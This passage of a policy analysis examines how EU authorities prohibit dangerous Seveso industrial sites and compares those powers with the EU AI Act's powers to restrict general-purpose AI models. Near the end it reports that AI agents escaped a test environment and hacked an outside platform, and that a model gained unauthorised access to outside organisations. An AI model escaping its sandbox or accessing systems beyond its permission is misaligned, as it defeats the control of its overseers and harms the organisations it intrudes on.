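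When the repairs are complete, the operator sends the authorities a letter with evidence that it has taken the measures they asked for. The authorities examine the request, visiting the site if necessary, and propose ending or continuing the prohibition. If the prohibition continues, the operator can do more work and apply again. It can also go to court at any point in this process, including after the authorities refuse a restart.

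Under this procedure, the operator must prove that the site is safe to restart, in line with the burden of proof in Article 5. The ammonia company would have to send more than an invoice for ten detectors, such as their calibration certificates and the results of a test in which gas at each detector closed the right valve. The authority should then repeat at least part of that test itself, because a certificate shows only that a detector worked in the supplier's workshop, not that someone connected it properly at the bay.

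An authority should also tell the operator by a fixed date whether it will lift the order, because each day of delay costs the operator money and the authority's inspectors may be busy elsewhere. Without such a date, an operator that has repaired everything may find it quicker to sue than to wait.

The harder question is whether the authority should look beyond the fault that led to the order. If nobody had maintained the detectors for two years, ten new ones may fail in the same way. *Feitenrelaas BASF Nederland*, a statement of facts by the Dutch public prosecutor (Openbaar Ministerie), describes a BASF plant at De Meern where this may have happened. In the years before 2014, the authorities found violations and unusual incidents there, and work in the plant stopped several times. The plant then released dangerous substances on 3 July and 9 September 2014, which led to a criminal investigation.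 The statement does not establish that the same weakness caused every stop, but after a second or third one an authority has good reason to ask for evidence about management and maintenance before it allows a restart.

The Belgian company whose permit the authorities suspended went through much the same steps of repair, verification and restart. But it decided not to use some parts of its plant again, perhaps because it concluded that they were not worth the cost of repair. A temporary suspension can therefore lead to the permanent closure of part of a site without the authority having to justify it.

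### Which decisions survived review

Respondents to Domján's survey described several decisions that operators contested. Some concerned permits rather than prohibition orders, but they raise the same questions of proof.

| Country | Decision | Result | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Prohibition of equipment leaking hydrogen sulphide, until repaired | Court upheld it | None given, but inspectors had traced the leak |
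| Hungary | Closure of a whole ageing plant by revoking its permit | Court annulled it | Insufficient proof |
| Bulgaria | Revocation of a permit after an accident | Supreme Administrative Court upheld it | None given |
| Bulgaria | Modified permit with new conditions | Supreme Administrative Court annulled most of it | The authority gave no reasons for the conditions, and its criteria were unclear |
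| Croatia | Stop at a petrochemical site without an approved safety report | Environment ministry rejected the appeal | None given |
| Italy | Decision by the Seveso authority, contested in 2019 | Regional Administrative Court suspended it | The operator had already begun to carry out the required measures |
| Netherlands | Two prohibitions | One challenge failed after several years, and the other was apparently withdrawn | None given |

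The two Hungarian cases are the best to compare because the same legal system produced opposite results. The order at the fertiliser plant covered only the leaking equipment. To win, the company would have had to show either that the tank was not leaking or that running it while it leaked was acceptable.

At the ageing plant, the authority believed that deterioration had become serious and that the site lacked the staff and equipment to operate safely. It wanted to close the whole plant, but age alone does not prove that a tank is weak. An authority could measure a tank's wall thickness at many points and compare the results with the design minimum. To close a whole plant because of deterioration, it would need such evidence for every important part, or for something on which all the parts depend. The authority in this case might have done better to first prohibit the use of the tank in the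 worst condition, although that would not have solved the shortage of qualified staff.

In Bulgaria, after an accident at a high-risk site, the authority inspected the site and required the operator to apply for a revision of its permit. After the revision, the authority revoked the permit. The court upheld the decision, though the respondent did not explain why. The revision probably helped the authority because the operator had to justify its permit, which created a record of what it could and could not demonstrate.

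The modified Bulgarian permit failed because the authority did not give reasons for its conditions, not because its facts were wrong. A few conditions survived, including a reduction in the quantity of explosives in the warehouses. The authority gave no reason for this one either, but the purpose of limiting explosives is obvious. If a condition's purpose is less obvious, the authority must explain it in writing when it makes the decision.

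The grounds for the Croatian decision were probably the easiest to prove, because nobody needs an expert to establish whether an authority has approved a safety report. But a senior authority within the environment ministry rejected the appeal, so the case is weaker evidence of how an independent court would treat an order based on missing paperwork.

In the Italian case, the court suspended the authority's decision because the operator, though in financial crisis, showed that it had already begun to do what the authority had asked. Suspending a decision is different from ruling it unlawful. The suspension is reasonable if the measures already taken had removed the danger, but harder to defend if they had not, because an order for new detectors protects nobody until they are installed. An authority that expects a challenge should inspect again shortly before the hearing, so that it can tell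 the court which measures are still missing.

The German respondent's authority mostly proposes prohibitions after an incident and keeps them in force until the company has taken technical measures to prevent another accident. The respondent wrote that this works "nearly perfect" without going to court. One reason may be that an operator finds it hard to call its measures adequate after they have just failed. Authorities should still not wait for incidents, because inspectors can collect equally convincing evidence from a leak before it injures anyone, as the Hungarian tank shows.

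These cases cannot show how often authorities win, because officials chose which ones to report and may have remembered some defeats less well than others. Officials also gave the reasons in just a sentence or two, but the cases suggest that a narrow order based on a fault that inspectors observed and recorded is easier to defend than one based on a general judgement about a whole site.

Disputes over an order can also last a long time. In Norway, two establishments dealt with an order to the authorities' satisfaction, but a third fought it for a long period and then closed. Dutch authorities expect particular difficulty in withdrawing a permit as a sanction. A municipal policy published in Gemeenteblad (2023) allows withdrawal only after the company has had a chance to comply, and warns that courts accept it only in exceptional cases, such as repeated violations. It also states that withdrawal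 is not very effective by itself, because it takes away a right but does not compel the company to do anything. This is a serious weakness when a site has a tank full of ammonia, because someone must still keep the tank safe after the permit is withdrawn.

### Dutch companies that stopped first

The Dutch respondent to Domján's survey reported that no prohibition had been "successfully implemented". After the authorities announced prohibitions, three companies stopped the affected parts themselves, so the authorities did not impose the prohibitions. Two companies stopped their activities and also went to court, though it is unclear from the answer whether they were among the three. One lost after several years, and the other case ended earlier.

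The word "successfully" is misleading here. If the purpose is to stop dangerous equipment, these cases succeeded, because the equipment stopped before the authorities had to use legal force. It also stopped at the two companies that sued, so the years of litigation did not necessarily leave anyone exposed to it. But the threat of an order probably worked only because the companies believed that one would follow.

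The 2012 shutdown of Odfjell's Rotterdam terminal is the best-documented Dutch example, and it was only partly voluntary. Two incidents in 2011 had prompted ILT, the national environment and transport inspectorate, to examine the terminal's permits and its compliance with them. According to MarineLink, the local government had received many complaints over the years, mostly about safety, and had responded with several formal warnings and penalty payments. On 20 July 2012, Odfjell was ordered to close five tanks that lacked cooling and fire-fighting facilities, and it later had to close another 50.

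On 27 July, the company's management and its chairman, Laurence Odfjell, met DCMR, the labour inspectorate and the fire brigade and presented a plan. *Safety Shutdown and Recovery Plan at Odfjell Terminals, Rotterdam* (2012) reports that the plan began with a controlled shutdown of the entire terminal within 24 hours. The company would check every fire-fighting system before it resumed operations, and until then no lorries, trains, barges or ships would load or unload. It also planned work on the cooling and extinguishing equipment of more than 140 tanks with carbon steel pipes.

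The company changed its management at the same time. A former senior executive returned as interim president of the terminal business on 25 July, and a consultant who had been advising the terminal for some months became its managing director, according to SWZ Maritime's *Odfjell Terminals Fires Managing Director* (2012). An authority will usually find it much harder to order a change of management than to order a company to repair pipes.

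Odfjell had stopped the terminal voluntarily, but the closure was still costly. By mid-September only 19 of the 283 tanks were back in operation. Shell, which had rented more than half of the capacity, had given Odfjell a month from 1 August to meet its safety obligations. It then ended the contract because it saw no reason to expect an improvement, as *Shell Ends Storage Contract with Odfjell* (2012) reports. Maritime Professional's *Odfjell Reports Weak Q4 2012 Chemical Tankship Market* (2013) reports that Odfjell still had significant losses at the terminal in the last quarter of the year.

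The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents and safety failures independently, opened an inquiry into Odfjell's Rotterdam terminal on 1 August 2012. ILT noted that the board would look at the permitting authorities as well as the company. Regulators had known about problems at the terminal well before July 2012, so the question of why it had not stopped earlier concerned them too. The board's report, *Odfjell Terminals Rotterdam Safety, during the 2000 - 2012 period* (2013), covered twelve years.

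The Netherlands presented a different kind of case to an EU expert group in April 2024. A plant near the German border that made surfactants, the active ingredients in detergents, had incidents between 2013 and 2016. The case probably ended in the criminal courts. Velthuis (2021), an overview of Dutch environmental case law, lists two judgments of 28 July 2021 by the Arnhem-Leeuwarden appeal court, whose district includes much of the German border. The court fined a company and sentenced a manager who had directed the offence, apparently to community service. The year and outcome match the surfactants case, but the overview does not name the company, so this identification is tentative.

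If it is correct, the appeal judgments came about five years after the last incident. A conviction may persuade other managers to take more care, but it comes too late to protect the people living next to the plant, for whom it matters more whether anyone stopped the faulty equipment in 2013.

### Voluntary and ordered stops

A voluntary stop can be faster and wider than an order. The orders against Odfjell covered 55 tanks, about a fifth of the terminal. To stop the other 228, the authorities might have had to show what was wrong with each group of tanks, whereas the company could stop them all within a day. But the voluntary stop followed years of warnings and penalty payments, which a fair comparison has to include. When the danger is obvious, inspectors can act just as quickly, as they did at the Hungarian fertiliser plant and in the Dutch category 1 cases.

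The authority also needs less proof for a voluntary stop. If a company agrees to stop using its unloading bay, the inspector does not have to show that seven broken detectors make its measures seriously deficient. This saves time but leaves the authority without a formal finding. If the company changes its mind three weeks later, the authority has to make its case from the beginning, and the detectors it tested may have been thrown away. Inspectors should therefore collect the same evidence for a voluntary stop as for an order.

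A voluntary stop is also easier to keep quiet. DCMR publishes summaries of its Seveso inspections and enforcement actions, and IMPEL suggested that it also publish a note when a company complies again. If a company stops before any enforcement action, neighbours may never hear about it. Odfjell's shutdown was widely reported because the terminal served much of the port's chemical industry. A voluntary stop at a small ammonia store would probably not make the news, even if 80 families lived beside it.

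The most important difference is who decides on the restart. Under an order, the authorities decide when the danger has ended, whereas after a voluntary stop the company does, unless it has agreed to something else. Its managers may be careful, as the Finnish respondent's comments about companies after accidents suggest, but they are losing money every day and were in charge when the measures became deficient. Odfjell's plan partly addressed this by making the restart depend on checks of the fire-fighting systems. Such a promise is still weaker than an order, because a company that breaks it has not necessarily broken the law.

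A voluntary stop probably also leaves the authority's duty under Article 19 in place, although one could argue that nothing is left to prohibit once the equipment is idle. The article covers "bringing into use" as well as use, and it makes no exception for companies that stop voluntarily. If the measures remain seriously deficient, the better reading is that the authority must at least forbid a restart until the company has corrected them. The Dutch practice of dropping a prohibition once the company has stopped is hard to reconcile with that reading, unless the company has also repaired the fault.

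The authority could accept a voluntary stop at once and follow it with a short order. At the ammonia store, the company would stop deliveries on the afternoon of the inspection. The next day the authority would forbid it to use the bay again until all ten detectors had passed a test in an inspector's presence. The order would place no extra burden on the company if it already meant to repair the detectors. The company might still appeal to protect its reputation or its position in a later claim for damages, as the two Dutch companies that stopped and sued may have done. No tanker would unload at the bay during the appeal.

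A company that does not intend to restart can go further and ask the authority to withdraw part of its permit. Velthuis's overview includes a 2021 judgment about a permit that was partly withdrawn at the site's request. If the ammonia company gave up its second tank in this way, its decision would become a legal limit, and a later owner could not simply refill the tank.

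## How often prohibition is used

For 2019–2022, nine of the 27 member states reported prohibiting the use of Seveso establishments because of seriously deficient measures. They did so at 67 establishments, or 0.6 per cent of the EU total, according to the European Commission's four-yearly summary of national reports.

### The official record

Authorities prohibited use at 67 establishments in four years, or about 17 a year. Some 11,000 establishments over four years make about 44,000 establishment-years, so the rate was roughly one prohibition in every 660 establishment-years. An inspector responsible for 30 average sites would expect to see one prohibition in 22 years.

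Few countries are close to that average. The European Commission's charts give the number of establishments for each country, and also how many upper-tier sites the authorities inspected every year:

| Member state | Establishments with a prohibition, 2019–2022 | Upper-tier establishments inspected at least once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 17 | 100% |
| Hungary | 16 | 100% |
| Italy | 13 | 22% |
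| Netherlands | 12 | 100% |
| Romania | 3 | 100% |
| Germany | 2 | 43% |
| Lithuania | 2 | 95% |
| Austria | 1 | 87% |
| Spain | 1 | 69% |
| The other 18 | 0 | 0% to 100% |

Four countries account for 58 of the 67 reported prohibitions. Germany, with a third of all Seveso establishments, reported two, and France, with 11 per cent, reported none. Latvia had at most about 500 establishments, because Poland, with the fifth-largest number, had only 4 per cent of the EU total. Latvian authorities therefore prohibited use at 3 per cent or more of their sites, compared with about 0.05 per cent in Germany. The Latvian rate is at least 60 times the German one, and it is hard to believe that Latvian sites are 60 times as likely to be seriously deficient.

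For the previous period, June 2015 to December 2018, the European Commission wrote that most member states had reported no prohibitions, but it gave no total in its text. It did give a total of 8,207 for coercive measures, a much wider category that includes fines and other sanctions. The Netherlands reported 4,023 of these and Romania 3,586, together 93 per cent. The other 26 member states, which then included the United Kingdom, reported 598.

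Neither the Netherlands nor Romania was among the five countries with the most establishments, so each had fewer than 900. Their authorities therefore took an average of at least about four measures per establishment. They probably counted every written warning, while most other countries did not. Romania's figures for 2012–2014 suggest this, since 1,537 of its 2,085 coercive actions were written notices and the rest were financial penalties.

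Those older figures come from Amec Foster Wheeler's *Analysis and summary of Member States' reports* (2017), a study that the consultancy wrote for the Commission about the last years of Seveso II. It lists what each country did after accidents, incidents and breaches:

- France limited or suspended activities at 16 establishments, 11 of them upper-tier, and issued corrective orders to 471.
- Poland took seven immediate decisions that suspended activities until the operator had made a change, and 401 decisions that required operators to remove irregularities.
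- Spain suspended operations completely at one establishment and partly at another.
- Italy twice banned the operation of certain installations and areas within an establishment.
- Latvia gave four warnings about suspending or restricting operations.
- Greece, Luxembourg and Malta reported that they had taken no action of any kind.

Without the Latvian warnings, the total is 27 suspensions or restrictions in three years. This total and the 67 for 2019–2022 measure different things, so comparing them does not show that authorities have become stricter.

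### What the numbers include

Twelve of the then 28 member states, including Germany, the Netherlands, Hungary and the United Kingdom, are missing from the 2012–2014 list. The question asked about the types of action taken, and Amec Foster Wheeler found that some countries described the powers their authorities had instead of how often the authorities used them. A missing country may therefore have closed several sites or none.

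France's list of 16 establishments combines those where a prefect limited an activity with those where a prefect suspended it. A suspension stops the activity, but a limit may only have required the company to keep less of a substance on site while the site kept running.

France then reported no prohibitions in 2019–2022, and Poland also reported none. A plausible explanation is that French officials do not count a suspension as an Article 19 prohibition when it follows a missed deadline in a formal notice, since it seems unlikely that prefects stopped suspending dangerous installations. Elsewhere, countries that stop sites by suspending their permits can likewise truthfully report no prohibitions.

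The total also does not show how much of a site each prohibition covers. Lithuania's answers to Domján's 2021 survey of authorities concerned individual pieces of hazardous equipment, whereas the Hungarian authority once tried to close a whole plant. Prohibiting the use of one piece of equipment and closing a plant would each add one to the total. Several orders against the same company may also add only one, because the Commission asks for the number of establishments, not orders.

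The legal ground is also uncertain. The Commission attributes all 67 prohibitions to seriously deficient measures, but the reporting form in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 December 2014* (2014) required countries to give only the number of establishments where authorities had prohibited use, not the reasons. Countries could have included prohibitions imposed because a document was late, which *Article 19 Prohibition of use* also allows. The next question on the form covered "other types of coercive measures" but listed prohibition of use as an example, so some of the 8,207 measures of 2015–2018 may be prohibitions too.

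Countries may also count closures under other laws as prohibitions. In its report for 2012–2014, Latvia mentioned 32 fines for breaches of fire safety provisions. If its officials later counted closures on fire safety grounds, that could help explain its 17 prohibitions.

The totals leave out voluntary stops, even when an authority pressured the company into stopping. They also don't show whether an order came before or after an accident. An authority uses the same power to close a damaged unit the day after an explosion as it does to close an intact unit because its valves are corroded, but only the second closure prevents a first accident.

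### The counts in the 2021 survey

Domján's survey included a direct question about cases and is the only source that separates prohibitions after accidents from the rest. The slides give 38 cases under Seveso III in the past five years, 35 plus "many" (Germany's answer) in the past decade, and 13 plus "many" (also Germany's answer) after an accident.

The ten-year total of 35 should not be smaller than the five-year total it contains. Two explanations are plausible. Germany may have given a number for the five years and "many" for the ten, in which case the true ten-year total is higher than 35. Or the figure of 35 may cover only the years under Seveso II. The summary table describes it as covering both directives, but the chart it comes from is headed "Seveso II". If it covers only Seveso II, the ten-year total would be at least 73 cases.

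The slides also give prohibitions an "efficiency" of 92 per cent, with no explanation of who judged this or by what standard. The figure would fit three failures among the 38 prohibitions, but that is only a guess. In any case, the officials were assessing their own decisions. "Efficiency" could mean that operators obeyed the prohibitions, that the prohibitions survived appeals, or that they prevented accidents, which nobody could have measured.

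The survey counted 38 cases in five years, and the Commission counted 67 in four. Part of the gap arises because Latvia, Austria and Spain did not take part in the survey. Without their 19 establishments, the Commission's total falls to 48. The two periods also overlap only partly.

The Dutch figures are harder to explain. In October 2021, the Dutch survey respondent said that the authorities had not successfully implemented any prohibition, yet the Netherlands reported prohibitions at 12 establishments for 2019–2022. The authorities may have issued the 12 orders after the survey, or other Dutch agencies, such as the labour inspectorate, may have issued them. The official figure may instead include prohibitions that the authorities announced and then dropped because the company had stopped. If so, the Netherlands counted cases that another country would have left out as voluntary stops.

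### What countries will report in 2027

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/113* (2025), which the European Commission adopted in January 2025, sets out a new reporting form. Member states must still report the number of "establishments, installations or storage facilities, or any parts thereof" whose use they have prohibited. Their first reports on the new form will cover 2023–2026 and are due by 30 September 2027.

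The old question mentioned only establishments, so some countries may have left out orders that covered only one tank. The new wording clearly includes them. This is an improvement, but the total could rise in 2027 even if no authority has become stricter. Countries will still report a number of establishments, so closing a refinery will count the same as closing one pump.

The European Commission dropped the question about other coercive measures. Given what the Netherlands and Romania reported, the old answers were of little use for comparing countries, but they did show how often the authority within a country chose a milder measure than prohibition. From 2027, that information will be available only if a country volunteers it in the free-text box.

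A new question should help more, because it will require countries to state how many establishments they were required to inspect and did not. The answers will help distinguish countries that carried out every required inspection and prohibited nothing from those that missed many inspections and may have prohibited nothing for that reason.

The form has no question about whether an order followed an accident, how long it lasted, or which ground it was based on. It also has no question about how often inspectors found measures seriously deficient. That would be the most useful number, because the duty under Article 19 begins with that finding.

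### Why prohibitions are rare

Three explanations are plausible: operators mostly comply, the threat of a prohibition is enough, or authorities are reluctant to use the power. If operators mostly comply, the power is rarely needed. If the threat is enough, the power is effective, but its effect doesn't appear in the statistics. If authorities are reluctant, some seriously deficient sites are operating when they should be prohibited by law.

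If operators mostly complied, even inspectors who visit often would find few serious faults, and prohibitions would be rare in every country with similar industry. Belgium's record for 2012–2014 is consistent with this. Its inspectors carried out 460 to 500 inspections a year and issued 13 orders for corrective measures over the three years, about one for every 110 inspections.

The French record fits this explanation less well. If France had roughly as many establishments in 2012–2014 as it did in 2018, about 1,300, then more than a third of them received a corrective order within three years. Most of these faults were presumably minor, since an overdue fire pump test can be enough for an order. But full compliance is not the norm there, so the explanation must be the weaker one that operators often break the rules but seldom seriously.

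Even in that form, compliance cannot explain the gap between Latvia and Germany. It is also hard to reconcile with prohibitions that follow accidents, as most of those proposed by the German respondent's authority do. If an incident reveals that the measures were seriously deficient, they were probably deficient before it too, so the site had been running in a condition that Article 19 does not allow, and the inspectors had either missed this or tolerated it.

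If the threat of prohibition were enough to make companies act, authorities would announce or threaten more prohibitions than they impose, and companies would stop or make repairs before a prohibition was imposed. The Dutch comments describe three companies that stopped the affected parts themselves after the authorities announced a prohibition. This is the best direct evidence for any of the three explanations, because the respondent described what happened and not just an attitude, but it covers only three companies in one country.

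Finland may be a second example. It reported no prohibitions for 2019–2022, and companies there may have made repairs in response to the deadlines and fines that come before a prohibition. But Finnish companies that keep a process closed after an accident apparently do so on their own judgement, so their reason would be compliance rather than fear of an order.

The threat of prohibition also works only if managers believe it. If no authority in a country has announced or imposed a prohibition for years, a manager could reasonably see the power as a formality. The threat is therefore a weak explanation for why some countries report zero prohibitions period after period, unless their authorities, like the Dutch, announce prohibitions that they then do not need to impose.

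If authorities were reluctant to prohibit operation, they would respond to serious faults with milder measures, or wait until an accident justified prohibition. The Belgian respondent comes close to saying this by describing prohibition as a last resort. The German preference for technical evidence that a court will accept also looks like reluctance, but it is more understandable, because an authority that expects to lose in court has a reason to wait, even if people living near the site would prefer it to act sooner.

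Poland issued 57 corrective decisions for every suspension in 2012–2014, and France issued 29 corrective orders for every establishment where it limited or suspended activities. Ratios this high could mean that authorities were reluctant to stop operations, or that nearly all the faults were small. Telling which is right would require information about how serious the faults were.

The Swedish respondent wrote that the authority very rarely uses prohibition but gave no reason, so the answer is compatible with all three explanations. Sweden reported no prohibitions in 2019–2022.

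Member states with higher inspection coverage were not more likely to report using prohibition in 2019–2022, even though an authority cannot prohibit unsafe operation it has not seen. Of the 15 that inspected all their upper-tier establishments at least once a year, only four (Latvia, Hungary, the Netherlands and Romania) reported any prohibition. Of the 12 with lower coverage, five did.

Eleven countries visited every upper-tier site each year and prohibited nothing, so a lack of inspections does not explain the result. The figures do not show whether inspectors found no serious deficiencies or found some and set a deadline for fixing them. The percentages also do not measure how thorough the visits were, since a morning of paperwork and a week of testing shut-off valves both count as an inspection.

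The lack of prohibitions in Greece may mean very little, because its authorities inspected 38 per cent of upper-tier sites annually and 19 per cent of lower-tier sites every three years. Greece reported no inspection programme based on a systematic appraisal of hazards, which would have justified longer intervals. Several countries also inspected less often because of the pandemic, so the EU total of 67 may be lower than in normal years.

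Italy is the one case where better inspection may have led to more prohibitions. In 2012–2014 its authorities inspected only 20 per cent of upper-tier sites at least once, which Italy blamed on organisational and financial constraints. It then changed the law so that operators pay for inspections through tariffs. By 2019–2022 a programme based on systematic appraisal covered all its sites. Italy reported 13 prohibitions for that period, compared with two partial bans for 2012–2014, but the two reports counted different things, which could also account for much of the increase.

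Compliance probably explains why prohibitions are rare overall, because most sites in most years are unlikely to be seriously deficient. It does not explain why two countries with similar duties differ so much. Part of that difference must come from how countries count prohibitions, and much of the rest from reluctance to issue them, at least in Belgium and Germany, where officials described this reluctance themselves. The threat of an order clearly works in the Netherlands, but there is little evidence that it works across the EU.

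### Accident figures

The European Commission (2025) announced that major industrial accidents in the EU had averaged under 22 a year in 2019–2022. It credited the Directive as a whole with improving safety, which does not show that the power to prohibit in particular caused the low accident rate.

That average appears to include events that were not major accidents. The EU's accident database, eMARS, contains 87 published events for the four years: 62 major accidents, 24 near misses and one "other" event. Dividing 87 by four gives 21.75, which matches the Commission's figure. The major accidents alone average 15.5 a year.

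The lower number does not necessarily mean that there were fewer accidents, because the data for 2022 are incomplete. The database has 26 events for 2019, 23 for 2020 and 29 for 2021, but only nine for 2022. The Commission notes that reports take six months to two years on average to arrive, and that it left out accidents still under investigation. When Amec Foster Wheeler studied the years 2000–2014, 101 of the 490 reports were still unpublished. With those included, there were about 28 major accidents a year, so a comparison with the 15.5 for 2019–2022 would exaggerate the improvement. The United Kingdom's departure also removed 8 per cent of the establishments.

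The casualty figures are also inconsistent. The European Commission reports 40 deaths in 2019–2022, but the yearly figures in its chart add up to 24.

Even with perfect data, prohibitions could directly explain only a small part of the accident rate. If each of the 17 establishments subject to a prohibition each year would otherwise have had a one-in-ten chance of a major accident in the following year, the prohibitions would have prevented between one and two major accidents a year, compared with about 15 that still happened. That assumption is pessimistic, since the average establishment's chance is about one in 700. Prohibitions may prevent more accidents indirectly, by frightening other operators into making repairs, but nobody has measured this.

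Comparing countries would not help much, because authorities often prohibit use after an accident. A country with more accidents may therefore report more prohibitions, which would make it look as if the power to prohibit made sites more dangerous. Data from outside the EU would not help either. Amec Foster Wheeler reviewed nine accident databases from around the world and could not conclude whether the EU was doing better than other regions, because no country outside the EU collected reports under a comparable definition of a major accident.

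## Powers to stop AI models in current law

The EU's AI Act has the closest equivalent to Article 19. It allows, but doesn't oblige, the European Commission to have a general-purpose AI model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. These measures apply to the model's availability on the market, not to what the developer does with it internally. California and New York require developers to publish safety documents and can penalise developers, but neither state's AI law lets an official order a halt.

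### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act is a 2024 regulation, so it binds companies directly, without needing national laws to implement it. General-purpose models are those that can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that put them on the market, called providers, must document them. If a model carries "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

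Suppose a company sells a model in the EU and relies on a filter to block requests for help with cyberattacks. The AI Office hears that the filter misses seven out of ten harmful requests. It would start by asking the company, under Article 91 of the AI Act, for its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the provider's answers are insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

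Under its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), its source code and the servers it runs on, up to every level of access that the company gives its own staff. The Commission can also require the company to switch off its logs so that the company cannot see what the examiners tried.

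Getting this access may be harder in practice. Seveso inspectors can usually drive to the tank they want to see. The New Indian Express article *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export control orders, and that an unnamed official admitted this could happen again.

If the tests confirm that the filter fails, the European Commission's *Article 93* offers three kinds of measure. The Commission may request:

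- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The first kind would not help much with the filter, because the duties on systemic risk are in Article 55. The second fits well, since the Commission could ask for a better filter. The third is the most drastic and has the vaguest trigger. Like the others, it applies "where necessary and appropriate", but requires no particular finding. A company told to withdraw its model would surely argue that the Commission needs at least as much evidence for a recall as for a new filter. That argument is good because EU measures have to be proportionate.

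The company can also offer commitments, such as adding a new filter within a month. The Commission may make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to competition law, where a company can settle a case without a finding that it broke the rules. Under Article 19 of Seveso III, by contrast, a promise of repairs does not remove the duty to prohibit operation.

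All these measures are requests. A company that refuses one risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The fine is a strong incentive to comply, but the model stays available while the company disputes the request or pays the fine.

### Urgent orders

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation gives the Commission a power that looks much more like a prohibition order. The Commission may order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight, so it could act on the broken filter without completing a full evaluation.

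This power took effect on 10 August 2026, when the regulation entered into force, but it may not survive a challenge in court. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A developer could argue that rules about procedure cannot create a power to ban a model, especially when the Act itself only lets the Commission request a withdrawal. The regulation's recitals explain its other main parts but do not mention interim measures.

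The Commission could answer that it needs the power to issue interim orders because a power to fine is of little use if the damage happens before the proceedings end. That is a practical argument for having the power, but it does not show that the Act grants it. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine the company for the underlying infringement instead.

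The text allows interim measures "before opening proceedings" but does not specify what happens to them afterwards. It also sets no maximum duration and no conditions for lifting an order.

### Must the Commission act?

If the AI Office tests an AI model's filter and concludes that there is a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission may request a better filter, accept a promise, ask for a recall or do nothing. A Seveso authority with an equivalent finding would have to prohibit operation.

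Article 79 of the AI Act gives national authorities a duty to act on risky AI systems, the products that companies build with models. If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not act in time, the authority must take measures to prohibit or restrict the system. The Commission has no such duty for the models themselves.

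One reason to leave the Commission a choice is that a general-purpose model has many harmless uses. Recalling the model over the filter would also affect hospitals, schools and software companies that never asked it about cyberattacks. But Article 19 addresses a similar problem by letting an authority stop one part of a site, and the Commission could likewise restrict one function of a model.

Discretion also exposes the Commission to political pressure. Most of the leading developers are American, and President Trump firmly opposes regulating them. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, wants the Commission to guarantee the AI Office political backing and operational independence. He also considers the office's current staff of about 125 far too small. An official with a duty to act can at least respond to pressure from a government by saying that the law leaves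 no choice.

### Training and use inside the company

The Commission's strongest measures keep a model off the market or take it away from customers. A model in training has no customers, so these measures would not stop the training, and a recall would not stop the developer from using the model internally. In Seveso terms, the Commission could ban the ammonia company from selling ammonia in the EU but could not order it to empty its tanks.

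Mitigation measures could reach further, because Article 93 does not limit them to the market. The Commission could, for example, ask a developer to stop running a model in a test environment that it can escape. But the Commission could do this only if the Act applies to the test.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption means the Act does not cover testing. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament agree, and say this leaves Europeans "unprotected".

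The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, rejects this. He told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

How good his argument is depends on the model:

- If the model was already on sale when the test went wrong, the exemption should not apply, because it covers only testing before a model reaches the market.
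- If the company releases the model later, Article 55 helps the Commission. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The company may then have to answer for how it tested the model, but only after the release.
- If the company never releases the model, Regnier's position is weak. A recital of the Act also leaves out models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

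The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and one could cite this to argue that an agent on another company's servers is no longer in an exempt test. But that phrase describes planned trials, and an escape is unplanned. Hacking another company may break other laws, but prosecuting it would not give authorities the power to stop a training run.

### What the Commission had done by December 2026

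The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, since his firm represents providers and he describes the document's title. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

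The Commission also began to mention its stronger powers in public. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Regnier told a press briefing on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the company to decide whether to release the system.

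In October 2026, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

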